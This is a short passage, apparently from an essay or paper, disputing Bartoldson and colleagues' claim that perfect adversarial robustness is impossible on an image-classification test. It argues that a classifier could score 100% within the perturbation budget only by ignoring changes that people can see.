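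Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this test, but that claim is too strong mathematically. The test counts the original label as correct whatever the attacked picture shows. If every two pictures from different categories differ by more than 16 levels in at least one pixel value, no attacked picture can be within 8 levels of both. A classifier could then, in principle, give the original label to everything within the budget and score 100%. It would have to label a picture "horse" even after the attack had made it look like something else to people, just as the certified MNIST classifier kept its old labels for new digits. A score far above 90% would therefore probably mean that the classifier was failing to respond to changes that people can see.
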